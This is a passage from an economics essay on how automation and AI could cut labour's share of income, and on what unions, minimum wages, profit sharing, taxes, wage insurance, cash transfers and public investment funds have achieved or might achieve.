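Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would also make poor countries catch up with rich ones more slowly, or not at all. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. If machines could run without workers, a large workforce would no longer attract investors. Each country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital its people already own. Poor countries could still become richer in absolute terms, but the gap would remain.

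Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reached a similar conclusion in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), using a model of a rich and a poor country that differ only in their general level of productivity. Robots that closely substitute for workers save more money where wages are high, so firms in the rich country use more of them. If investors can move capital between countries, they shift it to the rich one, and output in the poor country falls for a time.

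That model concerns machines that a firm must install in a particular place. A company in Kenya can use a chatbot that runs in another country, so poor countries may gain more from cheap AI services than from robots. Poor countries may still gain less than rich ones. Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF estimated in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. They attribute the difference to rich countries' industries, readiness to adopt AI, and better access to data and computing.

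Natural resources would help only some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil, but the profits go to the companies' shareholders. Trammell and Patel put income from natural resources at about 5% of the world total. Even if the poorest countries owned all of these resources, they would earn little from them compared with the income from machines. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

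Governments could tax the owners of AI, but companies may respond by investing elsewhere. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all their returns from both countries into the one with the lower tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, as it might in a fully automated economy, that takes about seven months.

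## What unions, wage laws and profit sharing have changed

Unions, wage laws and profit-sharing rules change what employers pay, so they can direct productivity gains to workers before taxes. Some have raised labour's share of income, while others have narrowed pay gaps or helped only the workers they covered.

### American unions since the 1930s

US income inequality fell as union membership grew in the 1930s and 1940s, and rose again as membership declined. To test whether unions contributed, *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 500 surveys from 1936 to 1986, mostly Gallup polls. In these surveys, about 980,000 people said whether anyone in their household belonged to a union. The government's main labour survey did not include a question about union membership until 1973, when unions were already shrinking.

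Union households had incomes 10% to 20% higher than similar non-union households throughout the period, and the difference was larger for less educated households. From the 1940s to the 1960s, union members also had less schooling than other workers, so unions mostly raised incomes that would otherwise have been low. Farber and colleagues estimated what incomes would have been if union households had earned the same as comparable non-union households. By this estimate, unions account for about 24% of the fall in household income inequality between 1936 and 1968 and about 10% of the rise from 1968 to 2014.

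This calculation leaves out effects on other workers. Non-union employers may raise pay to keep unions out. Unions can also reduce hiring at the firms they organise, which sends more people to compete for non-union jobs. Farber and colleagues therefore also compared whole states and years, which captures both effects. Their estimates of the effect on labour's share vary widely:

| Comparison | Change in labour's share when union membership rises by 10 percentage points |
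|---|---|
| The whole country in different years | About +4 points |
| States over time | +0.4 to +0.6 points |
| States that federal policy affected more or less in the 1930s and 1940s | +2.3 to +3.3 points |

The last comparison uses two changes in federal policy. The Wagner Act of 1935 protected workers' right to organise, and during the Second World War the government promoted unions at companies with defence contracts. In states where these policies increased union membership more, labour's share of income rose and the richest tenth's share fell. These states had no unusual changes in later decades, and defence spending in the Korean War, when the government did not promote unions, had no similar effect. But the New Deal and the war also changed much else, and Farber and colleagues urge "extreme caution" in applying the result to other periods.

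Union membership fell by about 12 percentage points between 1968 and 2014. The estimates from state data over time imply that this lowered labour's share of income by 0.5 to 0.7 points, while those from the 1930s and 1940s imply a drop of 3 to 4 points. Stansbury and Summers argue that the loss of worker power is a major cause of the decline in labour's share, which the larger estimates would support but the smaller ones would not. Farber and colleagues found no sign that stronger unions reduced states' income per person.

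### Union subsidies in Norway and right-to-work laws in the United States

Between 2001 and 2012, Norway raised its tax subsidy for union members from about 250 to 1,050 kroner a year for a member paying average fees. The subsidy covered a larger share of fees for workers whose unions charged less, so it encouraged membership more at some firms than at others. *Union Density, Productivity and Wages* (Barth, Bryson and Dale-Olsen, 2017) used this difference to study about 8,000 firms, mostly manufacturers.

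One more percentage point of union membership raised a firm's productivity by an estimated 1.7% to 1.8% and its hourly wages by 1.0% to 1.5%. Wages therefore rose by roughly 0.6% to 0.9% for each 1% rise in productivity, compared with 0.1% at French firms that bought robots. Labour's share probably still fell slightly at these firms, because pay rose by less than productivity. Wages rose more at more productive firms, which suggests that unions won part of the firms' extra profit.

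An 18% productivity gain from ten more percentage points of union membership is too large to expect at every firm. Barth and colleagues note that the subsidy mainly attracted young workers and people at smaller firms where union members were a minority. At such firms, a few new members could give the union enough to demand a collective agreement, which usually takes 10% to 25% of the workers in an occupation. The estimates may therefore reflect the effect of gaining an agreement more than that of each extra member.

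Several American states have made it harder for unions to raise money by passing right-to-work laws, which let workers covered by a union contract pay the union nothing. Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022), in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, compared five states that adopted such laws from 2011 onwards with states that never had them. The laws reduced the share of workers covered by union contracts by about 1.9 percentage points on average, and by 4 points after five years. Average wages fell by about 1.2%.

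If pay had fallen only for the workers who lost union contracts, each would have had to lose about half their pay. The usual difference between union and non-union pay is only about 16%, so some employers probably paid other workers less too, perhaps because they had less reason to fear that their staff would unionize.

Much of this result comes from public employees in Wisconsin, where the same law also restricted bargaining in other ways. Without them, the estimated effects are much smaller and often not statistically significant. Wexler (2022), in *Wage and Employment Effects of Right-to-Work Laws in the 2010s*, also found from employers' records that earnings fell, mostly in industries with many union contracts. Employment did not change significantly, so employers seem to have paid less for about the same number of workers.

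John DiNardo and David Lee (2004) compared American workplaces where a union narrowly won a vote to represent the staff with workplaces where it narrowly lost, and found almost no effect on wages. But many newly recognised unions in the United States never obtain a contract, and Fortin and colleagues suggest that votes are close where workers expect a union to achieve little. The result is therefore weak evidence about established unions with wide support.

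### Minimum wages

In February 1967, the US federal minimum wage began to cover farms, restaurants, hotels, hospitals, schools, nursing homes and some other services. These industries employed about a fifth of American workers and nearly a third of black workers. Derenoncourt and Montialoux, in *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality*, compared these industries with those the law had covered since 1938. Earnings in the two groups had moved in parallel before 1967. That year, earnings in the newly covered industries rose 5.3% relative to the others, because about 16% of workers there received raises averaging 34%.

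Black workers gained about twice as much as white workers. Derenoncourt and Montialoux estimate that the law accounts for more than 20% of the fall in the earnings gap between black and white Americans from 1965 to 1980. They also compared employment in states without their own minimum wage, where the law raised pay most, with employment in other states, and found almost no effect. At the usual statistical threshold, their results rule out a loss of more than 1.6% of jobs for each 10% rise in average wages.

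The law can have raised labour's share of national income only slightly, by at most 0.7 percentage points. A 5.3% raise for a fifth of the workforce would have increased the national wage bill by about 1% if those workers had earned average pay, and labour's share was 62%. The true effect must have been smaller, because these industries paid low wages and could pass some of the cost on to customers.

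*The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, by Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, examined 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. It compared the number of jobs that disappeared below each new minimum with the number added at or slightly above it. For example, if a state raises its minimum from $9 to $10 an hour, and 50 jobs that paid less than $10 disappear while 50 additional jobs appear at $10 or slightly more, employers have raised pay instead of cutting jobs. The study found that the total number of low-wage jobs was essentially unchanged over the five years after an increase. It also found some evidence of job losses in industries such as manufacturing, whose products compete with goods from elsewhere.

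### Whether higher minimum wages speed up automation

Manufacturers also buy more robots when the minimum wage goes up. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and four co-authors, uses import records to identify which American manufacturers acquired robots between 1992 and 2021. The data cover about 240,000 firms (Lichtenberg, *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs*, 2026). The strictest test compares firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which share a local economy but have different minimum wages. A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by 8.4%.

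The 8.4% increase is from a low base. If 1% of firms would have adopted robots anyway, it raises the share to about 1.08%. Lichtenberg describes similar findings from China, Germany and Turkey. In Turkey, medium and large firms used more robots after the minimum wage rose by a third in 2016. The American research does not measure what happened to workers afterwards.

Automation can increase while the number of low-wage jobs stays steady, because most of these jobs are in services that use few robots. The mix of jobs can also change without changing the total. Lordan and Neumark (2018) found that after minimum wage increases, low-skilled Americans held fewer of the jobs that were easiest to automate, and that older factory workers were among those hurt most.

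Automation triggered by a minimum wage is likely to be so-so automation. Suppose a worker earns $13.50 an hour and a robot can do the same work for $14. If the minimum wage rises to $14.50, the employer buys the robot and saves only 50 cents an hour. If the worker's labor was worth $16 an hour and the employer had used monopsony power to pay less, the higher minimum would have corrected an underpayment, but the robot would still be cheaper. A minimum wage can therefore raise pay without risking automation only where machines cost clearly more than the new minimum. Cheaper AI would leave fewer such jobs.

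### Seats on company boards

German law gives workers seats on many companies' supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee the managers. Until 1994, even small stock corporations had to reserve a third of the seats for workers. Germany then abolished the rule for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for most existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change.

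Companies with worker representatives on their boards did not pay higher wages or share more of their profit with workers than similar companies without them. They outsourced less work and invested more, which raised capital's share of their income. Board representation therefore, if anything, lowered labour's share.

This result contradicts a common fear that powerful workers discourage investment by claiming the returns. But workers with a third of the board seats can't outvote the shareholders, and German unions usually negotiate pay outside the boardroom, so the study cannot show what would happen if workers held half the votes or more. The seats gave workers information and some influence over how their company used machines, which may have protected jobs but did not raise pay.

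### Compulsory profit sharing in France

France has required companies with more than 100 employees to share part of their profit with staff since 1967. The standard formula is

payment to staff = ½ × (profit after tax − 5% of equity) × (wages / value added)

where equity is the money that the owners have invested in the company, including profits they left in it. The 5% stands for a normal return, so the company shares only profit above that level.

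For example, a company with 1,000 workers might have value added of €100 million and a wage bill of €60 million. If it has equity of €100 million and earns €20 million after tax, its excess profit is €15 million. The workers receive ½ × €15 million × 0.6, or €4.5 million, an average of €4,500 each.

At the start of the 1990s, the government extended the requirement to companies with 50 to 100 employees. Elio Nimier-David, David Sraer and David Thesmar compared these companies with larger ones that already had to share profit, in *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (2023). Labour's share rose by 1.8 percentage points at the newly covered companies, and the owners' profit share fell by 1.4 points. Investment and productivity did not change noticeably.

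Lower-skilled workers kept the extra money, but higher-skilled workers' total pay stayed the same, which suggests that employers offset the money with smaller raises. The rule therefore raised labour's share and reduced inequality within companies. By contrast, when American firms with valuable patents shared their gains voluntarily, most of the money went to better-paid staff.

The effect on a whole country would be smaller than 1.8 points if many companies were exempt or had no excess profit. Companies also tried to avoid the rule. Before the extension, unusually many companies had just under 100 employees, and this cluster disappeared once staying below 100 no longer let them avoid the rule. Profit sharing based on reported profit gives multinational companies a reason to record their profit in another country.

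### Agreements about machines

Some unions have bargained directly over automation. Until 1960, dockworkers on the US West Coast had work rules that limited the size of loads and required more workers than many jobs needed. Their union decided that it could not keep new methods out forever, so it negotiated the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which let employers introduce machines and use smaller crews. In return, employers promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the changes, and paid $29 million over about five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed weekly earnings.

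Employers gained far more than they paid, according to the economist Paul Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969). Registered dockworkers also did well, because they kept their jobs and could retire with a substantial payment. Casual workers did not get the same guarantees, and people who might later have become dockworkers got nothing.

Trade grew quickly during the 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, so dockworkers hardly needed the earnings guarantee at first. As shipping containers spread, the ports handled more cargo with far fewer hours of work. In 1971, the union began a strike that lasted more than four months, partly over who would pack and unpack containers. The agreement had made job losses gradual for existing members but had not prevented them. Nobody can separate its effects precisely from those of growing trade, and East Coast dockworkers also won income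 guarantees in the 1960s, so they don't provide a simple comparison.

Hollywood writers bargained over AI before it had replaced many of them. Their 2023 contract, which followed a 148-day strike, barred studios from treating AI as a writer or using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios could not require writers to use AI and had to tell them when material they were given was AI-generated. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series.

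These rules protected the pay of the writers studios hired, but they could not make studios order more series. The Writers Guild of America West reported that television writing jobs fell by about 42% in the 2023–24 season. The strike and production cuts explain that fall better than AI does, but it still shows that rules about the terms of each job give workers little protection when the number of jobs drops.

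The East Coast port contract of 2025 restricts machines more directly. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a 62% raise over six years. The final contract, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated equipment and attaches staffing guarantees to other new technology. The dockworkers' and writers' contracts both protect the workers they cover, but there is no evidence that either changed labour's share in the wider economy. Shippers and their customers may bear part of the cost if the ports become less efficient.

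### What would happen if employers needed few workers

Most of these interventions depend on employers needing workers. Suppose a strike costs a port $1 million a day because no cargo moves. If machines could handle 90% of the cargo without the strikers, the strike would cost only $100,000 a day, and the port would have much less reason to settle. But if the machines could move nothing until a few people did one remaining task, those people could still stop all the cargo. Bargaining power depends more on whether workers do a bottleneck task than on how many of them there are. That power also gives employers a strong reason to automate the task.

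Minimum wages would become less effective sooner, because they set the lowest hourly pay but do not require employers to hire anyone. If AI can do a job for $10 an hour, a $15 minimum gives the employer a reason to use AI unless customers want a person. Board seats for workers would also become less effective, because German law grants them according to the number of employees, and a company could become very large with too few employees to reach the threshold.

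Contracts that unions sign before automation can still give workers some protection after it. A company that has promised pensions or severance pay still owes the money when it no longer needs the workers, provided it stays solvent. The West Coast dockworkers could sell their work rules because those rules were still costly to employers at the time. A ban on machines offers less lasting protection, because the union has to renew it when the contract ends. By then, competitors outside the contract may have automated.

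Profit sharing has the best chance of remaining useful, because profit can grow as wages disappear, but the French formula would have to change. Suppose AI lets the company in the example above replace 900 of its 1,000 workers, so that its wage bill falls from €60 million to €6 million. Value added stays at €100 million, and profit after tax rises from €20 million to €60 million, with the rest of the savings going to computing and taxes. The payment to staff falls from €4.5 million to €1.65 million (½ × 55 × 0.06). The 100 remaining workers each receive almost four times as much as before, while those who were replaced receive nothing.

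The payment shrinks because the formula multiplies excess profit by labour's share of value added. Without the labour share term, the payment would be €27.5 million. Even then, most of the displaced workers would not benefit unless the company paid people other than its current staff. Former employees could keep a claim for some years, for example, but that would not help people who never found a first job. If every resident had a claim, the payment would no longer depend on employment, and it would work like a profit tax whose revenue the government distributes to the public.

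## What taxes, transfers, training and public funds have changed

A government can tax the gains from automation, whoever receives them, and spend the money on other people. Its tax rules also affect whether a firm hires a person or buys a machine. Governments have tried training, wage insurance, cash payments and public investment funds, but only in economies where most adults worked. Robot taxes and large public stakes in AI companies are still mostly proposals.

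### Taxes on workers and on machines

The United States taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that labour income is taxed at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of this decline came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

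Suppose a worker would do a job for $14 an hour after tax. A 30% tax raises the employer's cost to $20. A machine can do the same work for $19, including $1 of tax. The employer saves $1 by buying the machine, but the government loses $5 in tax. The economy as a whole is $4 worse off, because the machine uses $18 of resources to do what the worker would have done for $14.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the best tax rates are about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Switching to them would raise employment by 4% and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. Households would gain the equivalent of only 0.4% more consumption, partly because the extra work would reduce their free time.

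These rates depend on how much less people save when the government taxes their returns. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that saving responds to taxes about as strongly as work does. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, start from a different theory, in which taxing the normal return on capital reduces investment so much that the best rate is usually zero. They still recommend heavy taxes on profits above the normal return, where governments can identify those profits.

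### What tax cuts for companies did

A tax break called bonus depreciation shows what happens when machines become cheaper. Since 2001 it has let American companies deduct more of the cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. At a 35% tax rate, a company that buys a $1,000 computer saves $350 in tax over five years with or without the bonus. A 50% bonus gives the company more of that saving in the first year, which is worth about $21 at a 7% interest rate.

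Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, compared the third of manufacturing plants that benefited most from the tax break with the rest. The two groups had developed in parallel before 2001. By 2011, the plants that benefited most had increased their capital by 7.8%, total employment by 9.5% and production jobs by 11.5% relative to the others.

Average earnings at these plants fell by 2.7% relative to the others, because the plants hired more young workers and more workers with less education. After adjusting for this, Curtis and colleagues rule out a pay rise of more than 1.7%. The plants added jobs, but their productivity did not rise, so there was no productivity gain for workers to share.

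The employment gains are consistent with the idea that cheap automation displaces workers, because most equipment automates nothing new. Robots made up less than 0.3% of equipment investment worldwide in those years. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore recommend, among other reforms, lowering the general tax on capital but adding a tax on machines that take over human work.

The longer-run effect on labour's share is less certain. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, found that the same tax break raised employment but not average earnings in the counties that benefited most. Each additional job cost $53,000. Capital kept growing, which implies that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rose over time and may have exceeded 1. If it did, the tax break would eventually lower labour's share even though it created jobs.

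The 2017 reform also cut the main US corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. In *The Efficiency-Equity Tradeoff of the Corporate Income Tax* (2022), Patrick Kennedy, Christine Dobridge, Paul Landefeld and Jacob Mortenson compared companies that pay this tax with similar companies that received a smaller cut because their owners pay personal income tax on the profits instead. Sales, investment and employment grew at the companies with the larger cut. Pay rose for executives and for the best-paid tenth of each company's staff, but did not change noticeably for the other 90%. About 80% of the total gain went to the top tenth of earners.

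The comparison leaves out effects on both kinds of company, such as higher wages across a whole region. It still suggests that letting companies keep more profit is a poor way to raise typical pay.

### The case for and against a robot tax

Some economists favour a robot tax as temporary help for people who are too far into their careers to change occupation. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model a government that cannot set separate tax rates for routine workers. In their model, a robot tax supports these workers' wages but reduces output somewhat, and it is worthwhile until today's routine workers retire. After that, the best tax is zero, because younger people have been able to choose other work.

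The tax might be small even at the start. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) that the best rate for the United States is between 1% and 3.7%, using evidence on how robots changed wages in different areas. They also show that the best rate can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate a higher tax rate on automation, about 10%, if other taxes stay as they are. Their tax would apply only to tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. In their model, it would raise employment by 1.1% and labour's share by 1.9 percentage points. It would do little harm to output, because it would mainly prevent so-so automation, which saves firms hardly any money.

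Opponents of a robot tax reply that a government can usually raise the same revenue with less harm by taxing what people consume than by taxing the machines that produce it. The tax would also require a legal definition of a robot, and companies could avoid the tax by redesigning their machines or using software. The revenue would be small at first. If robots make up 0.3% of equipment investment, a 3.7% tax on robots raises about as much as a 0.01% tax on all equipment.

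In 2017 South Korea decided to cut a tax credit for investment in automation by up to two percentage points. This reduction in a subsidy is often called the first robot tax, though the credit also covered equipment other than robots. A company that bought a machine for $100,000 would lose at most $2,000 of credit and would still pay no tax for using the machine. The change could show whether a slightly higher price discourages automation, but not the effect of a substantial tax or of giving the revenue to displaced workers.

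### Training and wage insurance

The training programs with the best results prepare people for particular industries, such as health care or information technology. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg reviewed several American trials of such programs in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). The programs screened low-wage applicants, then assigned places at random. Training raised participants' later earnings by 12% to 34%, mainly because they got better-paid jobs rather than because more of them worked.

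Because of the screening, these results may not apply to everyone who loses a job. The trials also compare people who may be competing for the same vacancies. If a trained applicant gets a job that somebody else would have got, the trial's estimate includes the whole gain but not the other person's loss.

In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program, which offered training and longer unemployment benefits to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some government investigators approved applications more readily than others, which let him compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period their annual earnings were no higher.

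The same program offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 a year would receive $5,000 each year.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with workers slightly too young. Eligibility raised employment by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. People went back to work sooner, which raised their total earnings, and the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the program's cost. The government stopped admitting new groups of workers to the program in 2022.

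Wage insurance gives displaced workers a reason to accept a job quickly, but it works only if employers offer them jobs. The program also covered few workers at a time, so it cannot show what would happen if a large part of the workforce were looking for jobs at once.

### Cash that does not depend on work

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, whether they work or not. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, compares the state with a weighted combination of other states that had similar employment before the payments began. The dividend had no noticeable effect on the share of people in work, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, while extra spending in local businesses created jobs for others.

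A larger payment had a clearer effect on work. OpenResearch, a non-profit that received funding from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people, chosen at random from the same applicants, received $50 a month. According to Eva Vivalt and colleagues' *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), the larger payment reduced the share of recipients in the labour force by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' other income fell by about $1,500 a year, so most of the $12,000 they received each year was extra income.

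The trial involved too few people to affect local wages or prices, and recipients did not pay higher taxes to fund it. Giving $12,000 a year to all 340 million Americans would cost about $4 trillion, or roughly an eighth of the country's output.

When people work less today, governments lose tax revenue they depend on. This loss would matter less if machines did most work. Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments should then require work in return for payments only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as giving structure to their lives or keeping society stable.

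### Public funds in Norway and Alaska

Norway has put its oil revenue into a public investment fund that now owns about 1.5% of the world's listed company shares. The money comes from taxes on oil companies, the state's stakes in oil fields and dividends from Equinor, an oil company the state partly owns. The fund invests only abroad. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year, roughly the return it expects after inflation. Norwegians receive the benefit as public services rather than cash payments.

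Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, yet companies keep investing because they can deduct investment costs immediately when calculating most of the tax. Suppose a simpler tax takes 70% of revenue and refunds 70% of costs. A company that invests $100 gets $70 back, so it puts in $30. If the oil sells for $110, the company keeps $33, a return of 10%, the same as without the tax. If the oil sells for $200, the company keeps $60 and the state receives $140, having refunded $70. The state takes 70% of the profit without making a profitable investment unprofitable.

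Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a fund that invests well beyond the state's oil industry. The fund is worth over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident. The state can draw 5% of the fund's value, averaged over several years. That money pays for government services as well as dividends, which were $1,000 per eligible Alaskan in 2025.

A fund that holds AI companies would differ from the Norwegian and Alaskan oil funds. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes a sovereign wealth fund as one that invests surplus state revenue, but the US government has a large deficit. Norway and Alaska had a claim on the oil before any company drilled for it, and the oil could not move to another country. Private investors built the AI companies, and future ones could start elsewhere. Both oil funds hold many kinds of assets, while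 an AI fund would depend on one industry.

If a government buys the shares at the market price, it compensates the sellers, and taxpayers gain only if the shares return more than the money would have earned or saved elsewhere. If it takes the shares without payment, existing shareholders bear the cost. Korinek and Lockwood point out that the fund provides some insurance in either case, because its value is likely to rise when AI reduces labour's share of income and tax revenue from wages.

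### Raising revenue as wages shrink

Governments would collect less from taxes on wages just as more people needed support. Korinek and Lockwood show how far this revenue could fall. Very high tax rates make people work less, so even the best rate can raise at most

maximum revenue / output = s_L / (1 + ε × s_L)

where s_L is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to after-tax pay. The table sets ε at 0.5 and shows revenue as a percentage of output:

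| Labour share | Revenue from a 30% tax on wages | Maximum from any tax rate on wages |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 46% |
| 30% | 9% | 26% |
| 10% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 4.9% |

All American taxes now raise about 25% of output. Once labour's share of output falls to 30%, even the revenue-maximising tax on wages, a rate of 87%, could barely raise that much. Revenue from wage taxes could still grow in dollars if AI made output grow fast enough, but it would become small compared with the income of the people who own the machines.

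Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving from taxes on wages to taxes on consumption. A 25% sales tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, because in both cases someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 before tax. People who live on profits pay the sales tax when they spend that income. If the rate never changes, the tax doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction whenever people spend. Replacing all current American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%.

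Taxes on AI services fit this approach if they apply only to households. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, could work like a sales tax on a family's chatbot subscription. If companies also paid it, production would become more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour exempting business use and consider taxes on computing hardware a second choice as long as people consume most of what the economy produces.

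Consumption taxes work poorly if owners reinvest nearly all their profits, or if AI systems control the capital and use it for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such an economy to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the government should take about 4% of AI's capital each year, a rate based on how much people prefer income now to income later. Under other plausible assumptions, with capital that grows by 20% a year before tax, the rate is 11%.

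If this capital starts at $1,000 billion, a 4% tax raises $48 billion in the first year and an 11% tax raises $132 billion. But capital grows faster under the lower tax, so after about 14 years the lower tax raises more each year. The model leaves out the hardest problems in practice, because it assumes that the AI cannot hide its capital, move it abroad or resist the tax.

### What governments, politicians and AI companies proposed in 2026

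The most ambitious American proposal, a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would give the public a 50 percent stake in the leading AI companies. It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the companies would pay in shares, which a public fund would hold and could not sell. A board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate would control the fund's votes, and Sanders wants the board to be able to block decisions that would cause widespread job losses.

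The American Action Forum, a centre-right US policy group that opposes the bill, notes that companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to give the fund half. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

The fund could distribute 5% of its value each year. LPE Project, a US website on law and political economy, values the public's stake at $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. That matches Sanders's estimate of the initial dividend, but paying it would leave nothing for the housing, health care and education that the fund is also supposed to support.

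Because the fund could not sell shares, the companies would have to pay the money as dividends. The shareholders who own the other half would receive the same amount, so total dividends would be $700 billion a year. That is more than the roughly $600 billion that companies are expected to invest in AI in the United States in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

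President Donald Trump and OpenAI have discussed a voluntary version, in which AI companies would donate shares. Industry sources told Fortune (2026) that the stakes might be between 1% and 5%. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that Altman later suggested 5% from each leading company. The table compares the possible payments, assuming that every plan covers the same companies and pays out 5% of the fund's value each year:

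| Plan | Public stake | Yearly payment per American | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | About $1,000 | Introduced in the Senate |
| Voluntary donations, high estimate | 5% | About $100 | Under discussion, no published terms by July 2026 |
| Voluntary donations, low estimate | 1% | About $20 | Under discussion, no published terms by July 2026 |

Both approaches face legal obstacles. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. The LPE Project replies that the government need not collect taxes in cash, because the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929. According to the American Action Forum, Congress has to act even if companies donate their shares, because only Congress can establish the fund. The government has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM (Stan, 2026,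 *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), but it has not used them to pay the public a dividend.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed long-term income support if AI permanently reduces demand for workers. Roll Call reports that he would consider funding it with taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, and that he also suggested giving everyone an account that holds capital. None of these ideas has become legislation.

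In 2026 the United Kingdom went beyond proposals and launched a £500 million public fund, but its aim is to reduce dependence on foreign AI by investing in British AI start-ups. If the fund doubled in value, the gain would be about £7 per resident.

### What would still work with few wages and mobile capital

Training would help only as long as there were jobs that people did better or more cheaply than AI. Taxes that steer inventors towards technologies that assist workers would also lose their purpose as those jobs disappeared. Wage insurance would pay nothing to people who found no new job. Cash payments would still work, but only if the government could tax the owners of AI or owned part of it.

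Owners may try to avoid such taxes by investing abroad. In a fully automated economy, this could shift capital to a low-tax country within months. Existing data centres are hard to move, but companies can build the next ones elsewhere or assign their software and profits to a foreign subsidiary. Sanders's bill includes rules against moving offshore, but founders could still choose to start new companies outside the United States.

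Countries can limit tax competition by agreeing on a common minimum tax. More than 130 countries backed a 15% minimum on large multinationals' profits in 2021, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the agreement does little to stop countries from competing for them.

Land, mineral deposits and radio spectrum cannot be moved abroad, and Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on them to become more valuable as wages shrink. An AI company that needs a site for a data centre has to pay for the land, even if the company is registered in another country. These taxes would raise a lot only if a large part of the income from AI went to the owners of such scarce resources, and many countries have few of these resources.

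Sales taxes are also hard to escape, because the amount due depends on where the customer lives. But they reach the owners of AI only in the countries where those owners spend their money. If Kenyans buy AI services from an American company, Kenya can tax its own households' purchases, but the company's American shareholders spend their profits in the United States. A Kenyan sales tax would therefore mostly move money between Kenyans.

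Countries without AI companies could instead buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway does with its oil money. They would receive part of the profits without persuading any company to move or stay. But the countries that most need this income have the least money to invest, and shares become more expensive once other investors expect AI to do most work.
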